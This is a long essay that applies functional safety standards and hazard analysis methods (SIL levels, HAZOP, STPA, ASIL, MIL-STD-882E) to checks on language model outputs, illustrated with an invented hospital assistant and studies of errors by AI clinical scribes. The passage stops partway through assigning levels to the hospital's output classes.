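# Matching checks on language model outputs to the harm an error could do, using functional safety methods

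## What functional safety standards do and why they might apply to language models

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering concerned with equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm, such as a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor guards against the same danger, but it falls outside functional safety because it does not have to do anything. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the field's main standard, draws this contrast in its introduction to the field, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005). Under that standard and related ones, engineers determine what would happen if a protective function failed, grade the function by those consequences, and follow stricter design and testing requirements for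 higher grades.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, now write text that people and machines act on, such as code, contract summaries and suggested drug doses. Some of it needs careful checking before use and some needs hardly any, and whoever deploys a model has to decide which. Functional safety is an obvious place to look for a method, since its practitioners have spent decades matching the care they take to the consequences of failure. It is less clear whether their method would work for language models.

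### A vessel with an automatic shut-off

Lundteigen's university lecture notes, *Functional Safety* (2026), work through an example of a vessel that separates gas from liquid. The incoming mixture would be explosive if it escaped into the air. An ordinary control system keeps the vessel running normally, but about once a year an outlet valve closes when it should not, and pressure builds up.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the vessel's explosive contents. A hazardous event is a situation in which the hazard may lead to harm, here a pressure above the vessel's design limit. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. No plant runs at zero risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable. In this example, the tolerable frequency is one hazardous event in 1,000 years. Without protection there would be one every year, so the designers need to cut the frequency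 by a factor of 1,000.

They do it with two devices. One is an automatic shut-off: a sensor detects high pressure and a programmable controller closes the inlet. This is a safety function, a job that brings the equipment into a safe state, which is a condition where the hazard cannot cause harm. The other device is a mechanical relief valve that lets the excess gas out. Each rise in pressure is a demand, an occasion on which the protection has to act. If the shut-off fails on one demand in 100 and the relief valve on one in 10, then:

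1 event per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 event per 1,000 years

The multiplication holds only if the two devices fail independently. If a blocked pipe could disable both, which is called a common-cause failure, the true figure would be much worse than one in 1,000.

The next step is to give the shut-off a grade, called an integrity level. IEC 61508, the main standard, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). A failure chance of one in 100 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level, SIL 2. This level applies to the shut-off function, not to the vessel. The relief valve has no level because the standard does not cover purely mechanical devices.

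| Level | Chance of failing on a demand | Factor by which it cuts the risk | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

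A level includes more than numbers, though, because equipment fails in two different ways. If the shut-off valve sticks because of wear, that is a random failure, and engineers can estimate its rate from the records of many such valves. If a programmer typed the wrong trip pressure into the controller, the shut-off will react too late every time, in every plant that runs the program, until somebody corrects it. This is a systematic failure, which comes from a fault in design or specification and recurs whenever its cause does.

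Engineers have traditionally treated software failures as systematic. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, states that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The standards therefore require rigour from software developers instead of a measured failure rate, and the amount of rigour depends on the level. For example, IEC 61508 highly recommends systematic checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language only at SIL 3 and above.

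### The main standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard, first published in 1998 and now in its 2010 edition, and many industries have based their own versions on it. Carmakers use ISO 26262, whose automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, the strictest, with ordinary quality management for anything below A. Developers of aircraft software use DO-178C, whose levels run in the opposite direction, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) matches the scales by approximate failure rate, with one failure in a billion hours for aviation's A and one in 100 million for automotive D, but adds that treating the levels only as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice. Each industry also has its own tables for converting a description of the harm into a level.

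Until the 1980s, plants ran their safety logic on simple electrical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, Lundteigen recounts, many safety professionals doubted that they belonged in safety systems. They objected that software was harder to inspect, its faults could stay hidden for years, people could change it too easily, and nobody had an accepted way of developing it. All of these complaints now come up in arguments about language models. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer them for ordinary software, and programmable safety controllers are now standard equipment. This precedent is encouraging, but a reviewer can't read a language model against a specification the way they can read ordinary code.

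### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each token is chosen. The model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure called the decoder then picks a token, often by a weighted random draw, the token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats. This cycle does not by itself include checking whether the text is true.

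In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Over three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format.

Their explanation has two parts. First, birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so a model that has seen a birthday once or never has little basis for getting it right. Kalai and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that after the initial stage of training a model's rate of false statements about such facts should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear once, one should expect errors on at least 20 percent of birthdays. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Second, models so often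 guess instead because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so developers who tune models to score well are tuning them to guess. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that training on human ratings improves truthfulness on several tests, but also evidence that it can reward answers that merely sound right.

The three different birthdays illustrate a separate property, that the same prompt can produce different answers. The most obvious cause is the random draw. Some variation remains without it, because a server processes many users' requests in batches of changing size, and the batch size can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-42* that turning off this kind of batching would fix the problem but severely slow the service. The input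 may also differ without the user noticing, for instance when the system retrieves another document or a database has changed. In an agent, a program that lets a model take actions, one different token can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer service agent that checks an account on one run and recommends passing the case to a human on another.

Repeatability would make such systems easier to test, but a repeatable model could still suggest the same wrong dose every time.

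For these reasons people put checks around models. An external check is the verification of an output by something other than the model that produced it: a program, a second model, a source document, a test or a person. Take a model that suggests drug doses, and suppose that one suggestion in 100 is harmfully wrong. A simple program compares every dose with the published maximum and blocks those above it, which catches 90 percent of the harmful errors. The arithmetic is that of the vessel:

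1/100 × (1 − 0.9) = 1/1,000

The 90 percent is the check's detection coverage, the share of harmful errors it catches. The one in 1,000 is the residual error rate, the share of all outputs that are harmfully wrong and get past the check. The model corresponds to the vessel's ordinary control system, and the check corresponds to the shut-off. Every wrong output that reaches the check is a demand on it, and withholding the output is the safe state, at least when a missing answer does no harm itself.

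### Does AI need an integrity level?

Braband and Schäbe make the clearest argument for applying the method to AI in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which predates today's chatbots. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland. They consider whether AI needs a SIL by looking at how engineers already analyse hazards. A control system takes readings from sensors and operates equipment, and its level depends on the consequences of its faulty behaviour. The analyst doesn't need to know how the control system works inside, so they treat it as a black box, which could contain an AI system. The analyst can therefore set the level by the usual methods, and only the rules for assessing whether the system meets it may have to differ.

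They say that a nursing robot that hands out medicine or carries patients would surely need a safety level, as would a self-driving car. An assistance system normally would not, if a human can always override it. For speech recognition, face recognition and data processing, it depends on how people use the result. This last point matters most for language models, because the same model can rewrite a patient leaflet and suggest a dose, so a single level for the model would make little sense. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, reaches the same position from aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never a generic vehicle for all purposes. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

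IEC's introduction suggests that text can have a safety level. Its examples of safety-related systems include railway signals, emergency shut-downs and "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety". The standard defines harm as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment, which excludes much of what a bad contract summary could cause. But IEC also allows the standard to be used where a failure would have serious economic consequences.

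One of the software tables in IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. That entry concerns how to build a system that meets a level, so it does not stop anyone from working out which level a use of AI calls for. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the reasons for the entry, including that it is hard to predict and verify what an AI system will do. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI. Braband and Schäbe think the entry applies only to AI that reconfigures a system after a fault, and leaves room for AI as the control function itself. A third edition may end the dispute. The 61508 Association expects it in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page, and a draft on the website of the British standards body BSI would bring some AI into scope, part of it only under extra requirements. ISO and IEC had already done preparatory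 work in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469.

Khlaaf is more doubtful and names two limits on applying these techniques to AI. One is that the tolerable risk of a given harm becomes hard to determine when a model can fail in new ways that nobody can quantify. This seems only partly right. The number of overdoses a hospital will tolerate does not depend on whether a model or a doctor made the mistake. But the list of hazardous events does become harder to complete, because an opaque model that can write anything can fail in ways the analyst never thought of.

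Khlaaf's other limit is harder to overcome. The techniques that give engineers confidence in software, such as code analysis, mathematical proof and thorough testing, do not transfer well to a model whose design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) add in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone is not enough where people need very high confidence, so classical assurance also requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design.

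Braband and Schäbe propose treating an AI system's errors as if they were random failures and counting them toward the same limit as hardware failures. At SIL 1, the probability that a function fails on demand may be at most 0.1. They allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, then reserve half of the algorithm's share for statistical uncertainty, which leaves 0.025 for dangerous misclassifications. At SIL 4, the combined limit for hardware and algorithm is only 0.0001. They find the calculation complicated even for a toy system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number. Khlaaf would object to the whole approach on the grounds that failure rates do not uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. A language model's errors resemble both random and systematic failures. They occur at a measurable rate over a given mix of prompts, but many have causes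 in the training that will recur on similar prompts, so the rate may not hold when the mix changes.

AI models can fall far short of these targets. Lohn found in 2020 that the best image classifiers failed more than once in 100 uses, which fits the lowest SIL at best. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railway applications, still puts the usual aim for AI models at 80 to 99 percent accuracy and judges this too low for the railway's integrity levels. The comparison is rough, because accuracy counts every error and an integrity level concerns only the dangerous ones. A model that is wrong once in 100 answers, but nearly always harmlessly, might meet a higher integrity level than its accuracy suggests, though someone would have to show that it does.

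Braband and Schäbe offer two ways to avoid that burden. The AI system needs no level if its errors have no critical consequences. Otherwise, a simpler system that meets the required level can act as an external check, reviewing every dangerous decision and blocking the harmful ones.

Their argument therefore leaves two separate questions about language models. The first is whether people can assign levels to output classes, meaning groups of outputs with the same use and the same consequences if wrong. The second is whether anyone can show that a model and its checks together meet the assigned level. By studying what a wrong dose does to a patient, a hospital could decide today that dose suggestions call for SIL 3, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 1,000 demands. But to show that its checks miss no more than one harmful dose in 1,000, it would need evidence about errors it has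 not yet seen.

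## Sorting outputs into classes and finding their hazards

An output's hazards depend on how it is used, so the thing to analyse is an output in a particular use. A pharmacist writing a quiz about prescribing errors might ask a language model for the sentence "Take 10 mg of methotrexate every day" without harming anyone. On an arthritis prescription, the same sentence from the same model could kill someone, because arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week.

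Safety engineers treat commands to machines the same way. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) gives the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. Braking is necessary after landing but dangerous during take-off, so an analyst can't say whether a brake command is safe without knowing when the computer gives it.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models, rating each use by how independently the model works and how much damage a mistake could do. It rates a tool that suggests better wording for technical requirements as low risk, partly because an engineer has to approve every change. It rates a tool that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them as high risk. It counts this second tool as fully automated, even though a person reads the answer, because that person can't tell whether the answer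 is right.

Analysing every output separately would be hopeless, so the analyst sorts them into output classes by use and consequences.

### The hazard table of an invented hospital

In an invented example, a hospital's assistant produces five classes of output: information leaflets rewritten in plain language, consultation summaries written into the patient's record, draft replies to patients' messages, suggested drug doses, and orders for drugs and tests entered through a software tool.

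The analysis of dose suggestions starts with how the assistant is used. The assistant reads the record of an adult inpatient and suggests a dose of a drug that a doctor has already chosen. The doctor then prescribes that dose or a different one. The analysis depends on these details, so it would no longer hold if staff began using the assistant for children, whose doses often depend on their weight.

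Next the analyst lists the ways a suggestion could fail. The assistant could fabricate a kidney test result and adjust the dose to fit it, or omit a warning that patients on the drug need blood tests. It could give the wrong value, such as ten times the correct dose, or read another patient's record and make a suggestion for the wrong person. It could recommend the wrong action, such as raising a dose when the patient should stop the drug. The suggestion could also come too late, after the doctor has prescribed from memory.

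The analyst then traces each error to a hazardous event. A tenfold dose on a screen becomes hazardous when the doctor prescribes it, because the patient could then receive an overdose. Finally, the analyst notes who could still prevent the harm. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse can each do so only if they have the information to notice the error. A nurse may well question ten tablets where one is usual, but would probably not spot a dose based on a fabricated kidney result.

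Part of the hospital's hazard table might look like this:

| Output class | Example of a wrong output | Hazardous event | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet rewrites | Omitted: a leaflet on blood thinners loses its list of bleeding signs | Patients with internal bleeding stay at home | The editor who approves the leaflet |
| Consultation summaries | Wrong value: "no allergies" for a patient who reported a penicillin allergy | Another doctor prescribes penicillin | The doctor who signs the note; a pharmacist or nurse who asks about allergies; the patient |
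| Replies to patients | Wrong action: a patient with chest pain gets advice to book a routine appointment | The patient delays emergency treatment | The staff member who approves the reply |
| Replies to patients | Wrong recipient: the reply contains somebody else's test result | The patient stops a drug they need | The staff member; the patient, if the result looks odd |
| Dose suggestions | Wrong value: ten times the correct dose | The doctor prescribes an overdose | The doctor, the pharmacist, the nurse |
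| Orders | Wrong recipient: the drug goes on the chart of a patient with the same surname | A nurse prepares the drug for the wrong patient | The pharmacist; the nurse, by checking what the drug is for |
| Orders | Too late: an urgent antibiotic order waits in a queue | A severe infection goes untreated | A nurse who notices that no drug has arrived |

A single bad leaflet can reach hundreds of patients, and nobody checks it again after the editor, so leaflets may not be the safest class even though they look it. A wrong order affects one patient, and a pharmacist and a nurse may still check it. The level each class needs will depend on how many patients an error can reach and who checks the output later, as well as on the worst possible injury.

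### Guide words for finding errors

The six kinds of error above are a reasonable start, but an analyst who works from a short list will miss others. Engineers in the process industries have used a more thorough method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), since the 1970s. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) describes it as a team examination of a system, part by part, for deviations from what the designers intended. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), the team finds these deviations by combining each attribute of a part, such as pressure, with each of a set of guide words, such as "more" or "no".

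The attributes of a dose suggestion include the drug, amount, frequency, patient and timing. Combining the guide word "more" with "frequency" identifies the methotrexate error, in which a patient takes a weekly drug daily. Combining "other than" with "patient" identifies the hazard of the wrong patient receiving the drug.

Several guide words fit mistakes that researchers have found in notes by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, compared notes from three commercial scribes with transcripts of the consultations. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had doctors grade notes from their own clinics. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (2026) tested a scribe that also uses video, on simulated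 conversations about patients' medicines.

| Guide word | Meaning | Error in an AI-written note | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The intended thing is absent | The patient answered a question about allergies, and the note left the answer out | Fox and colleagues |
| More | Too much | A 145 mg product became 160 mg | *Vision-Enabled AI scribes* |
| Less | Too little | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day, became 500 mg four times a day | Fox and colleagues |
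| As well as | Something extra | A choice between two antibiotics became two prescriptions | Fox and colleagues |
| Part of | Only some of it | An instruction to continue a drug under certain conditions became "take for one month" | Taylor and colleagues |
| Reverse | The opposite | The note recorded that a patient with swollen, red knees had denied both symptoms | Fox and colleagues |
| Other than | Something else instead | Ibuprofen became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug | Fox and colleagues |
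| Before | Wrong order of events | A heart tracing that staff had yet to arrange became one already done | Fox and colleagues |

The "before" row is easy to overlook because every word in such a note may refer to something somebody actually said. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* (2026) found the same fault in summaries of calls about heart attack patients. When a doctor said a drug was ready or under consideration, the summary sometimes recorded it as given. A receiving team that believed the summary might withhold the drug.

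Guide words don't guarantee a complete list. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) points out that no systematic method exists for adapting them to a new field, and that the results depend heavily on the team. Fox and colleagues also found an error that fitted none of the published schemes for classifying scribe mistakes. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and two of the scribes recorded the splint as the treatment given.

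### Unsafe actions by models and people

HAZOP, used this way, examines one output at a time, while systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines who controls what. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), STPA rests on the observation that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, or control action, the *STPA Handbook* then asks whether it could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. Applied to an order for insulin, they are:

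- The order is missing, and a patient with dangerously high blood sugar gets no insulin.
- The order exists, and a patient whose blood sugar is already low gets insulin.
- The order comes at the wrong time, for instance before the latest blood sugar result.
- The order lasts too long, and the doses continue after the patient has stopped eating.

Each of these is an unsafe control action. The final step is to work out how it could come about.

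A consultation summary informs a doctor who gives commands, but is not a command itself. STPA still covers it, because the final step is to find reasons a doctor might give an unsafe order, and a wrong summary is one possible reason. HAZOP is more direct for the hospital's text classes, while STPA is better suited to orders and to hazards that arise between the model, the software around it and the staff.

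The diagram also includes people as controllers. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) uses STPA to look for ways clinicians could cause harm by relying too much on an AI system or misreading its output. In the hospital, signing a summary is a control action that is unsafe if the clinician hasn't read the summary.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards identified include a report emailed with unresolved validation errors and an unlogged call to the model. Testing the model alone would not reveal either one. The hospital's equivalent might be an order that goes through before the dose check finishes.

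Finding hazards this way takes work. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025) covers a single radiotherapy workflow and finds 496 unsafe control actions arising from 119 control actions. Many of them involve passing information between different manufacturers' systems. Language models may speed up the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) finds them effective at working through a similar checklist. But a language model that helps to analyse language model errors could have the same blind spots as the system under study.

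### How serious are errors in clinical summaries?

A hazard table lists what could go wrong, but to judge the risk, the hospital also needs to know how often serious errors occur. Researchers have seldom studied this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. Obika, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Safety principles for medical summarization using generative AI*, proposed building on existing safety standards. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, did something similar, using a method they adapted from medical device certification.

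The researchers ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly to see how different prompts and workflows affected notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations. Each note went to two doctors from a group of 50, who compared it with its transcript sentence by sentence in both directions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. A statement without support in the transcript counted as a hallucination, and a relevant fact missing from the note counted as an omission. Either was major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

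| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of hallucinations) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they made up over three quarters of major errors. A hospital that checked its summaries only for invented statements would therefore miss most of the major errors. Omissions are also harder for a reviewer to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) explains that a clinician can see a false statement on the page, but has to reconstruct the consultation from memory to notice that something is missing.

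The number of errors depended heavily on the prompt. With one structured prompt, 25 notes contained 4 major hallucinations and 24 major omissions. A revised version reduced these to 1 and 10. Having GPT-4 first extract a list of facts and then write the note from it produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, although this design sounds safer. A class of outputs can therefore have the same hazards while its error rate changes severalfold.

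Asgari and colleagues rated overall risk by combining the likelihood of an error with the harm it could do, each on a five-step scale. Harm ranged from a passing minor injury to the death of several patients. The likelihood scale is too coarse for functional safety. Its lowest step covers everything below 1 percent, so one error in 200 notes and one in 20,000 get the same rating. A sample of 25 notes is also too small to distinguish those two rates. Even if one note in ten had a serious error, about 7 percent of such samples would contain none. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the study started from the company's own product prompts.

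Systems newer than GPT-4 still make serious errors. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes in the summer of 2026 and obtained 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. About 31 percent of the notes had at least one error that survived. The figure falls to about 25 percent if we exclude invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of the 33 in total.

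These rates depend heavily on who counts the errors and what standard they use. When Fox and colleagues gave one of the reviewing models a more lenient instruction, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9 percent to 79 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the notes in their sample had an error. Omissions made up 23 percent of the findings of Fox and colleagues, compared with about 90 percent of the errors in Asgari and colleagues' study. A hospital shouldn't use any of these rates in a risk calculation without knowing how the researchers counted errors.

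The kinds of error are more useful for a hazard table, though they vary by product. All 53 cases in the main group of missing diagnoses came from one scribe. The other two scribes produced every note that recorded examination findings from a remote consultation with no physical examination. So a hospital that changes its supplier should redo its list.

Severity grades also depend on the patient. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' study used a scale from 0 to 5 and found errors of grade 4 or 5 in 19 of 356 notes from real visits in 2024. Failing to mention a CT scan got a 5, while falsely stating that a patient was taking methadone got a 3. Both grades could be right for the patients concerned, even though they look inconsistent.

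Counting errors without regard to harm can rank models in the wrong order. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four models on reading Indian outpatient prescriptions. Claude Opus 5 fabricated the most details overall (2,211, against 1,771 for GPT-5.6), but GPT-5.6 fabricated the most details about medicines (600, against 549 for Claude Opus 5). Muse Spark 1.2 fabricated the fewest in both categories, but that still included 446 details about medicines in roughly 600 runs.

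*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England also found these errors in real NHS records. The NHS uses 27 AI scribes, none of which is a regulated medical device.

### Outputs that change use, mix classes or fit none

The hospital's classes work only if each output is used as the analyst expected. A doctor might copy a dose from a rewritten leaflet into a prescription, although the editor checked the leaflet only as general information. The hospital can't reliably prevent this by forbidding it. It would do better to put the dose check in the ordering system, where it can catch a wrong dose from a leaflet, the assistant or the doctor's memory.

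Consultation summaries are meant to be used later, both by other doctors and by the assistant when it suggests a dose. The hazard analysis for the summary class therefore has to cover the consequences of every later use of the record. If a summary wrongly halves a patient's dose, as in the paracetamol example, the assistant might suggest the halved dose, and a check that compared the suggestion with the record would find that they matched. The wrong record would be a common cause of the wrong suggestion and the check's failure to catch it.

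A single answer can also belong to several classes. A reply to a patient might give the clinic's opening hours, explain a test result and say how many tablets to take. The simplest solution is to check the whole reply as strictly as its most dangerous part requires, which is safe but slow. The alternative is to separate the parts. Asgari and colleagues' better prompts told GPT-4 to list each medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose in a fixed format, which a program could easily pick out. Free text is harder, since "double it until Friday" is a dose without a number. If one reply in 20 contains a dose, and the sorting program misses 2 percent of those, then:

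1/20 × 2/100 = 1/1,000

One reply in 1,000 would contain a dose that nobody had checked as a dose before it reached the patient. The sorting program is therefore part of the protection, and the hospital needs evidence that it works.

Staff will also ask the assistant for things that nobody listed, so the hospital needs a sixth class for these requests. Because the hospital can't predict the consequences of an error in this class, it should either block the requests or keep the answers out of the record and the ordering system.

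For a general chatbot, nearly every output falls into that sixth class. IEC describes HAZOP as a technique for examining "a defined system", and *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns that a study can give doubtful results if its limits are too wide or poorly defined. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise note that hazard analysis depends on assumptions about the environment a system will operate in. A chatbot company can assume very little, even about users who don't intend to misuse the product. It often can't tell whether the methotrexate sentence will end up in a quiz or on a prescription.

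The company could sort outputs by their worst plausible use and treat every dose as one that somebody will take. STPA takes a similar approach by defining unsafe control actions in terms of a worst-case environment. This would protect the patient but add needless checks to the quiz. The company would also have to list dangerous subjects instead of uses, and that list has no obvious end either.

Agents are easier to analyse when they act through a fixed set of tools. A company can go through "send a payment" and "delete a file" much as the hospital goes through "enter an order". This is still a lot of work, because analysts typically find several unsafe versions of each control action, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes. "Answer the question" is harder to analyse because, although it is also a single action, it could be unsafe in an unlimited number of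 contexts.

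## How consequence, exposure and controllability become a level

The hospital still has to convert each row of its hazard table into a level before it can decide how much checking an output class needs. Carmakers, the US military and the US drug regulator use rules that differ enough to give the same output different levels.

### The automotive rule

Under ISO 26262, analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales, which Lohn lists:

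| Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|
| S1: light or moderate injuries | E1: very low probability | C1: simple to control |
| S2: severe injuries, survival probable | E2: low probability | C2: normally controllable |
| S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | E3: medium probability | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
| | E4: high probability | |

Exposure is the probability that the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how easily the driver or the people at risk could avoid the harm by reacting in time. The three ratings together give the ASIL, with QM standing for ordinary quality management:

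| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

The level in the table depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything less gives QM. At ASIL A or above, lowering any one rating by one step therefore lowers the level by one.

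*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example from a real car project. A car is slowing down for an urban junction at 40 km/h when a fault makes it accelerate, while someone is crossing 33 metres ahead. Cars approach junctions very often (E4) and the person crossing could die (S3), but the driver has room to react (C1), so the experts chose ASIL B. Without that room, the rating would be C3 and the level ASIL D.

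The analyst assumes that the fault has happened and rates what could follow, so how often it occurs does not affect the level. Its frequency matters later, when engineers have to show that the fault is rare enough for that level.

Lohn gives some typical results: D for an airbag that inflates when it shouldn't, B for the loss of a front or rear camera, and A for the failure of both rear lights. Lohn also expects some systems to move to higher levels as cars become more automated, because drivers will be less able to step in. Similarly, the level would rise in a hospital that stopped asking doctors to confirm the assistant's orders, even though the model was the same.

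### The military rule

Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, analysts assess software by combining severity with the amount of control the software has. The standard leaves probability out of this rule on the grounds that the failure probability of a single software function can't be estimated from past data. The current revision is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

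Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cost at least a day of work or $100,000, and negligible ones cost less. The result is a criticality index, where 1 is the strictest:

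| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the software acts and nobody can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: independent safeguards have time to step in, or a person must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: a person must complete the command, or the software informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
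| 4: the software informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An index of 1 means that the developers must do the most analysis and testing, not that the software is unacceptable. If they skip that work, the programme manager has to decide whether to pay for it or ask a higher authority to formally accept a high risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises MIL-STD-882E for giving little detail on how to reduce each grade of risk, and draws on the automotive standard for guidance.

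### The drug regulator's rule

In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes a rule for rating the risk of using AI models to support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The document takes its main ideas from ASME V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote for physics-based computer models of medical devices. Two ratings determine the risk. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do, regardless of how the model contributes to it. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence.

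In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, so every trial participant has spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants an AI model to decide who can safely go home. A wrong decision could be fatal, and the model is the only basis for it, so consequence, influence and risk are all high.

In the other example, an AI system inspects every vial of an injectable drug to see whether it contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch by other means. The FDA therefore rates the influence as low and the risk as medium.

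That reduction seems too generous for some errors. If the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a batch of 10,000 and 5 percent of the batch is wrong, the sample will include at least one bad vial about 92 percent of the time. If only one vial is wrong, the chance of including it is 0.5 percent. The sample is therefore very unlikely to catch an isolated mistake, which is the kind a language model often makes.

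The US health department still lists the FDA document as a draft. In July, Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the pace of the agency's AI work was uncertain because its commissioner and chief AI officer had left. In August the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in patient care, as Reuter (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes the approach under discussion for medical devices as competency-based. The 2025 draft concerns evidence about drugs, so it wouldn't bind a hospital that uses an assistant, but the hospital could borrow the method.

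### Levels for the hospital's five classes

Before the invented hospital can try the automotive and military rules on its own output classes, it must make two decisions that neither standard settles.

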